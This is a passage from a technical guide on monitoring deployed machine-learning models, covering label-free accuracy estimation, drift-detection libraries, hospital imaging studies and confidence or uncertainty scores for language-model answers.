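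NannyML recalibrates the probabilities first if this reduces the calibration error on reference data. Even then, CBPE cannot estimate an accuracy below 50% for a two-class model that picks the more probable class, because the model's confidence in that class is never below 0.5. A newer method, PAPE, also adjusts the calibration to the new mix of inputs by giving more weight to reference cases that resemble current ones. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1-score and AUROC in tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, with all the datasets taken from US census data.

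| Estimate | What it assumes about new data |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average confidence still equals accuracy |
| Average thresholded confidence | The old threshold still separates the right share of inputs |
| CBPE | Probabilities are still calibrated, and no inputs come from regions the model has never seen |
| PAPE | The same inputs still have the same chance of each label, and the reference data includes similar inputs |

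Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of shift. For example, suppose a program labels anyone with a cough as ill. At first, 10% of patients are ill, and 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones have a cough. The program is right 89% of the time, and 17% of patients have a cough. Later, 45% of patients have a cough. The program is now right 85% of the time if the increase is because half of patients are ill, but only about 61% of the time if it is because more healthy patients have a cough. Without labels, no method can distinguish these two cases.

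An outbreak that has made half the patients ill could explain why 45% of patients now have coughs. If ill and healthy people each cough as often as before, accuracy is now 85%. Alternatively, a nearby clinic may have started sending over its patients with coughs. If a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as before, accuracy is now 75%. The share of patients with coughs is the same in both cases, so a developer has to know something about the cause to choose between the estimates.

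### When every score stays level

The hardest case is concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. Suppose a bank's model predicts that certain applicants will repay their loans, with an average confidence of 0.90, and 90% of them do. Then interest rates rise, and only 75% of similar applicants repay. If the model's inputs are income, debts and age, new applicants look just like the old ones. The share flagged stays at 5%, mean confidence stays at 0.90, and all the methods above still estimate an accuracy of about 90%.

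According to NannyML, developers cannot identify concept shift without labels except in very specific cases. A developer should therefore keep labeling a small random sample of inputs, even when there has been no alarm. Ten inputs a day give 300 labels a month, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Labels from human reviewers are not a substitute, because reviewers mostly see the inputs with low confidence or high outlier scores. The sample must also include answers that the application accepted.

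### Alibi Detect, NannyML and Evidently

Three widely used libraries compute these signals, but they suit different kinds of data:

| Library | Data | Main calculations | Licence | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi Detect | Tables, text, images, time series | Tests for changes in inputs, features or uncertainty | Business Source License 1.1 | 0.13.0, December 2025 |
| NannyML | Tables | Accuracy estimates, tests for changes in inputs and outputs | Apache 2.0 | 0.13.1 |
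| Evidently | Tables and text | More than 20 tests and distances for changes in each column | Apache 2.0 | 0.7.23, September 2026 |

Alibi Detect is the best fit for a neural network that classifies images. Seldon's *Alibi Detect* lists detectors that compare the network's hidden features between two periods, and one that compares the uncertainty of its predictions. The library also has detectors that process inputs one at a time. But it is no longer open source in the usual sense. Seldon's release notes, *v0.12.0 (2024-04-17)*, record the change from an Apache licence, and in early 2025 Seldon charged $18,000 a year for use in production.

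NannyML uses CBPE to estimate the performance of classifiers and a second method for models that predict a quantity. It can then rank alerts about changed inputs and set aside those for changes that don't affect the estimated performance. Although the library is for tables, CBPE needs only columns of predictions and probabilities, so a developer could also use it on the outputs of an image classifier. Soda, a data-quality company, bought NannyML in June 2025. In *Soda has acquired ML monitoring startup NannyML*, Masschelein promised to keep the open-source library maintained.

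Evidently compares each column of recent data with a reference set. A developer can save confidence scores and outlier scores as columns and monitor them like any other. According to Evidently AI, the default for reference sets of up to 1,000 rows is a significance test, such as KS, at the 5% level. A table with 20 unchanged columns will therefore produce about one false alarm per check.

With more than 1,000 rows, Evidently instead measures the distance between the two distributions and reports drift if it is 0.1 or more. For numerical columns, the distance is in units of the standard deviation, so Evidently reports drift if every confidence score drops by 0.1 standard deviations. But if each check covers only 100 recent inputs, the mean alone will move that far by chance about a third of the time. The default limit is more sensible for batches of 1,000 or more.

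### Do alarms match losses of accuracy?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, in which Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took between 2016 and 2020. They fine-tuned a network to recognise 14 findings and checked whether monitoring would have detected the arrival of COVID-19.

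At each step, the test compared 500 images from each of two periods, using the network's outputs and a separate summary of each image. It then shuffled the images between the periods many times to see how often chance produced an equally large difference. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, while the network's average AUROC hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues take this as evidence that tracking accuracy can miss real changes in the patients. For someone who wants to detect lost accuracy, though, it was an alarm without a measured loss. The measurement was also limited. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, and a network can keep its AUROC on the old findings while having no way to report a new disease. In addition, the labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

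The study also shows that monitoring can require a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues gradually increased the share of men, a test on 500 images never came close to detecting the change. With 4,000 images, the test detected it only after they had replaced 40% of the sample with images of men. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect that many. Sensitivity also differed between groups. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over. A developer who monitors only the data as a whole could therefore miss a change that affects one group.

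In another hospital study, changes in the scores did coincide with drops in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a network that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers tested it on images from a different scanner manufacturer, a different age group and a different department. AUROC fell in all three tests, and the distribution of the network's probabilities changed, though only marginally for the different department. The developers chose these abrupt changes for the test, so the scores may track performance less closely in ordinary use.

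Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) tested more systematically whether alarms match losses. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, darkening or rotating them, and gave them to two existing networks. One alarm compared the networks' features before and after the change, and the other compared their logits. The feature alarm went off in 97% of cases and the logit alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, each went off in 3% to 7% of tests.

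The feature alarm can go off when nothing important has changed, because features can change without affecting the logits. Badea and colleagues constructed six such changes, which left every network output the same. The feature alarm went off for all six and the logit alarm for none.

They then tested how well each signal predicted the size of the loss for kinds of alteration it had not been fitted to. The results depended on how they measured the loss:

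| Signal | Error in predicting Brier score loss | Error in predicting AUROC loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Difference in features | No clear improvement on 1 | 0.57 |

Always guessing the average loss would give an error of 1. The shift in average probabilities was therefore a good guide to changes in the Brier score but a poor guide to changes in AUROC, while the feature alarm's statistic was a good guide to AUROC but a poor one to the Brier score. The link between the shift in probabilities and the Brier score is partly built in, because the Brier score is calculated from the probabilities. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of network and alteration.

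Both networks were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better ones showed a similar gap between feature and logit alarms. A more serious limitation is that the alterations were artificial. None of these studies measured how often an alarm in a live system was followed by a loss of accuracy. In the company network described earlier, the outlier score flagged most of the unfamiliar Zoom traffic, but that was also a single, abrupt change. Until there is better evidence, it is safer for a developer to treat an alarm as a reason to collect labels than as a measurement of harm.

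### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to look at the inputs behind the alarm. A changed image size, a faulty camera or a batch of duplicates can shift every score, and fixing the cause may be enough. Badea and colleagues suggest checking equipment and processing after a feature alarm even if the predictions are stable.

If the inputs look genuine, the next step is to label a random sample of recent ones. For example, if 160 of 200 answers are right, accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. That is enough to conclude that an earlier accuracy of 90% no longer holds. A separate sample of flagged inputs helps find new classes, but mixing it into the random sample would make accuracy look worse than it is.

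The sample should reflect the current mix of inputs. Suppose a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and the developer always labels 90 men and 10 women. If women now make up 90% of patients, the model's true accuracy is about 81%, but the accuracy measured on the sample will still be about 91%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example as a reason to monitor inputs even when labels are available.

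The right response depends on what the labels show:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration have not changed | Keep the model and add recent data to the reference period |
| Confidence is too high or too low but still ranks answers well | Refit the temperature and reset the thresholds |
| The model makes more mistakes on known classes | Retrain it on labelled recent data, and send more answers to review in the meantime |
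| Many inputs belong to a new class | Collect examples, add the class and retrain |
| The error rate is unacceptable and no quick fix works | Withdraw the model |

Recalibration is the quickest remedy, because a few hundred labels are usually enough to fit one temperature. But it can't correct wrong answers, and the new temperature may not suit the old inputs if they return. Retraining changes the features and logits, so the developer has to set new thresholds and collect scores for a new reference period.

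The developer needs to plan in advance for withdrawing the model. If reviewers normally handle 10% of 1,000 inputs a day, withdrawing the model raises their workload from 100 cases a day to 1,000. Unless an older model or a simpler rule can take over some of these cases, the application may have to stop accepting inputs until the developer fixes the problem.

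## Confidence scores for the answers of language models

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with softmax, and uses the probabilities to pick the next token. These probabilities estimate how likely each token is to come next and don't measure whether the finished answer is right.

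Different wordings can also have the same meaning. "Bram Stoker" and "It was Stoker" are the same answer to "Who wrote *Dracula*?", so a low probability for one may only mean that the model could have phrased the answer differently. Another difficulty is that users can rarely measure how unusual a prompt is compared with the training data, because the data covers an enormous amount of text and companies often don't disclose what it includes.

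Free-text answers are also harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, which a program can check against a key. Researchers often use another language model as the grader, and its mistakes then affect every measured accuracy and AUROC.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and one of 20 tokens gets 0.12. The score therefore penalises long answers even when they are just as likely to be right. The usual correction takes the geometric mean:

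score = exp((1/L) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i. Both answers now get 0.9.

The average can stay high even when one word is doubtful. Suppose an answer has 19 tokens with probability 0.99 and one token, the year of an event, with probability 0.30. The answer's score is 0.93, although the year may well be wrong. The minimum token probability, 0.30, would reveal the problem, but it also drops when the model splits its probability between two acceptable ways to start a sentence.

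Token probabilities are also harder to interpret as confidence when a model reasons before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the token "42" in the final answer has a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Token probabilities require no extra calls to the model, but they are available only if the software returns them. Most interfaces to the leading commercial models don't return them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Comes from Experience*.

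### Confidence in words

A developer can also ask the model to state a confidence, such as 90%, along with its answer. This works with any model and needs no extra call, though asking for the confidence separately takes one. The number is generated text, so it may not match the model's accuracy.

A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" when it is given its own answer and asked whether that answer is true. It requires one extra call to the model and access to token probabilities.

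### Agreement and semantic entropy

Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Self-consistency samples several answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence score. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Suppose ten samples for the *Dracula* question fall into three groups:

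| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bram Stoker | 7 | 0.7 | 0.360 |
| Mary Shelley | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Sheridan Le Fanu | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings. Dividing 1.16 by 3.32 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this does not mean the answer has a 65% chance of being right. Self-consistency gives the main answer a score of 0.7.

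The grouping matters because the seven Stoker answers might all be worded differently. A second, smaller model checks whether one answer implies another, and two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other. "Bram Stoker" implies "an Irish novelist", but the reverse isn't true, so they would go in separate groups. Ten answers make 45 pairs to check in both directions.

The calculation above counts answers and needs only their text. Another version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, so it also requires those probabilities.

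Two other scores, Deg and EigV, use the similarity between each pair of answers. Deg is 1 minus the average similarity over all 100 ordered pairs, including each answer with itself. EigV is a smoothed count of the groups. If answers in the same group have a similarity of 1 and all others 0, Deg is 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100, or 0.46, and EigV is 3. Both scores can also use partial similarities, which avoids a firm decision about which answers mean the same.

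All of these scores depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before each token is sampled. At a temperature close to zero, the samples are nearly identical, so agreement is high even when the model's uncertainty is high. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore not valid at another.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's hidden activations whether its answer is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the activations at the last token of the answer and choose the layer that works best on validation data. The developer needs access to the model's activations and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. After training, the probe adds almost no computation.

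The requirements of the different scores are:

| Score | Access to internals | Extra calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | None | None or one |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One |
| Self-consistency, Deg, EigV | None | Often five to ten |
| Semantic entropy | None if it counts answers, token probabilities if it weights them | Often five to ten, plus the grouping model |
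| Probe | Hidden activations | None |

### Stated confidence in recent tests

Language models often state far too much confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, with these results for four of them:

| Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 0.234 | 0.522 |
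| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 0.235 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 69.3% | 0.292 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 65.6% | 0.300 | 0.664 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same calibration error, but only Gemini's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. A developer could use labelled examples to correct Gemini's scores, but this would not help much with GPT-4o, whose stated confidence is nearly the same whether it is right or wrong. The paper's alternative gives the model the same table in several formats and measures how much the answers agree. This reduced the calibration error by 45% to 63% and raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC to 0.735.

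Newer models can also be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% of them were right. Confidence below 90% was a useful warning, since four of those five answers were wrong, but it flagged only 4 of the 26 mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

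Some models were better calibrated on mathematical proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an overall calibration error of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest of five confidence levels, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A developer could therefore have relied on GPT-5.2's answers at that level but not Gemini 3.1's, even though the two models had the same overall error.

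Token probabilities can be just as overconfident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) analysed 554 decisions by GPT-4.1 in a collaborative placement task. The average confidence based on token probabilities was 0.97, but only 53% of the decisions were right. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 16.5 reduced the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. Asking the model directly for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.15 and an average confidence of 0.55, close to the accuracy.

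The directly elicited confidence still carried little information. Its AUROC was 0.65, and its average squared error was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.249 from always stating 0.53.

### Sampling against single answers

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of scores here. It tested 16 scores on trivia questions, school mathematics and short programs, using models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Deg and EigV had the best average rank over seven measures of performance, followed by the plain product of token probabilities.

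That ranking comes from four small models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and differences between the scores can be tiny. For the smallest Qwen3 model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.70 for Deg, EigV and semantic entropy, and 0.71 for the length-corrected token probability, so sampling many answers brought no benefit over scoring a single answer. All 16 scores had a calibration error of at least 0.40 in this test, so a developer would have to calibrate any of them before applying a cost rule.

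Stated probability and P(True), which rely on the model's judgment of its own answers, each did about 10% better on the larger models in each family than on the smaller ones. A ranking based on small models may therefore underrate these scores for large models.

### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers to the *Dracula* question were "Mary Shelley", semantic entropy would be 0 and self-consistency would be 1.

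Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They counted an error as repeated if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They then tested four open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on trivia and science questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs across models and datasets for separating each kind of error from right answers:

| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
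|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Of the scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied between samples, but it was often worse than random guessing at detecting errors repeated in every sample. This is partly due to how repeated errors are defined. All samples agree on them, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the errors look more certain than the correct answers. Token probabilities, P(True) and probes don't use agreement between samples, but they also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones.

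In larger models of the same families, varying errors became much rarer, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. The overall AUROC falls as the share of repeated errors grows. If semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on varying errors and 0.45 on repeated ones, its overall AUROC is 0.81 when a fifth of errors are repeated and 0.63 when three fifths are. It is unclear whether the trend continues in the much larger models of 2026, but a better model does not necessarily make sampling more reliable.

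Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations and combined this probe's score with that of the probe on the model that wrote the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, this raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The best combination with the larger model gave its probe 85% of the weight, so most of the useful signal came from the second model.

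### Using a record of past answers

A confidence score can also use how often the model was right on similar tasks before. Zhang and colleagues propose XConf, which records the model's graded answers and the confidence it stated for each. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past cases most similar in both task and stated confidence, and calculates the share that were right. It also prompts the model with these cases to get a revised confidence. The final score is the average of this share and the revised confidence. For example, if the model states 0.90, 30 of the 50 similar answers were right, and the revised confidence is 0.70, the score is 0.65.

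The tests covered four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on nine benchmarks. XConf matched or beat the AUROC of self-consistency with ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons while generating only one answer. Running the model ten times is often impractical on tasks with many steps, such as repairing software. On such tasks, abstaining on the 10% with the lowest XConf scores raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

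XConf also had much lower calibration error than self-consistency, but this comparison is uneven because only XConf learns from graded answers. A new application has no graded answers. XConf can use another model's instead, which usually makes calibration slightly worse, but this fails where the two models make different errors. XConf always retrieves 50 cases, even if none is very similar, so the score for an unfamiliar task moves towards the model's usual success rate, which may be much too high.

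### LM-Polygraph, UQLM and probly

LM-Polygraph and UQLM are open-source Python packages that calculate most of these scores, but they return different kinds of numbers. According to LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*, version 0.5.0 has more than 30 methods. LM-Polygraph returns the prompt, the generated answer, the model's name and an uncertainty value. Higher values mean more uncertainty, but the scale depends on the method, so a developer can't use the same threshold for two methods.

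These values are easy to misread, as the package's own example shows. For the question "Who is George Bush?", it selects mean token entropy and prints an uncertainty of −6.50, although entropy cannot be negative. The printed value probably comes from an older example. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) uses the same question with mutual information between individual tokens and the prompt. That measure can be negative, and the printed value there is −6.86.

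LM-Polygraph is the better choice for research on models that run on the developer's own computers, because many of its methods need access to the model's internals. It also works with models accessed through an online interface, but offers fewer methods for them.

UQLM, a package from the healthcare company CVS Health, is designed mainly to be easy to use. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single function that generates answers and scores them. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answer is less likely to be wrong. Like Cleanlab's scores, they are not necessarily probabilities, but the package includes a tutorial on calibrating them.

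Besides using sampling and token probabilities, UQLM can have other language models judge an answer, or combine several scores in a weighted average. Users can tune the weights on questions with known answers. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, found that the tuned combination usually did better than any of the individual scores in it, though they also developed UQLM.

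One score is rarely enough for a long answer, since a biography may have nineteen correct facts and one wrong date. UQLM can split the answer into separate claims, score each claim by comparing it with other sampled answers, and remove claims that score below a threshold. UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* rates the cost of this method as high because it requires several generations and many comparisons. The method will also keep a false claim if the model repeats it in every sample.

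The probly library includes a smaller case study on language models. It calculates semantic entropy, which sorts answers into groups, and spectral entropy, which uses the similarities between answers instead. It can also split the uncertainty by generating clarified versions of the prompt. For example, "Who won the final?" might become separate questions about the men's and women's finals. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous question and is aleatoric. Hofman and colleagues present the case study as an illustration, not as a test of how well these scores find errors.

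### Outlier scores for prompts

An outlier score for a prompt could measure how much the prompt differs from the model's training text. Developers can compute this score if they trained or fine-tuned the model on a known dataset, but not if they use a commercial model with undisclosed training data. A more practical score compares the prompt with the requests that the application was built to handle.

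These two kinds of outlier score can differ for the same question. A question about visas is out of scope for a bank's chatbot, but the underlying model may have been trained on a lot of text about visas and answer correctly. The application still needs a confidence score as well, because the model may give a wrong answer to a question that is in scope, such as one about an obscure bank charge.

Most of the methods apply the distances used for images to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. LM-Polygraph includes the Mahalanobis distance and its relative version, and both need example texts to define what is normal. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the distance to chatbot requests. According to the paper, the method works well with large datasets, but a new chatbot may have only a few examples of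 each type of request. The paper therefore proposes a correction to the covariance.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tests outlier scores for systems that look up answers in a collection of documents. The scores use only some directions of the embeddings, and they detected out-of-scope questions about equally well on four datasets with either of two methods for choosing those directions. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that irrelevant features weaken distance scores.

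With text, distance-based scores can also miss unusual prompts, because a prompt has one embedding per token and the usual method averages them. Suppose the tokens of normal prompts all have values near 0 on some feature, while an unusual prompt has half its tokens at −3 and half at 3. Both prompts average about 0, so no distance between averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* (2026) demonstrates this failure on artificial data and replaces the plain average with a learned, weighted one.

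An application can calculate an outlier score before the language model generates an answer, so rejecting out-of-scope prompts saves the computation needed to generate and sample answers. To find out whether the score also predicts wrong answers, a developer would have to let the model answer a sample of the rejected prompts and grade the results.
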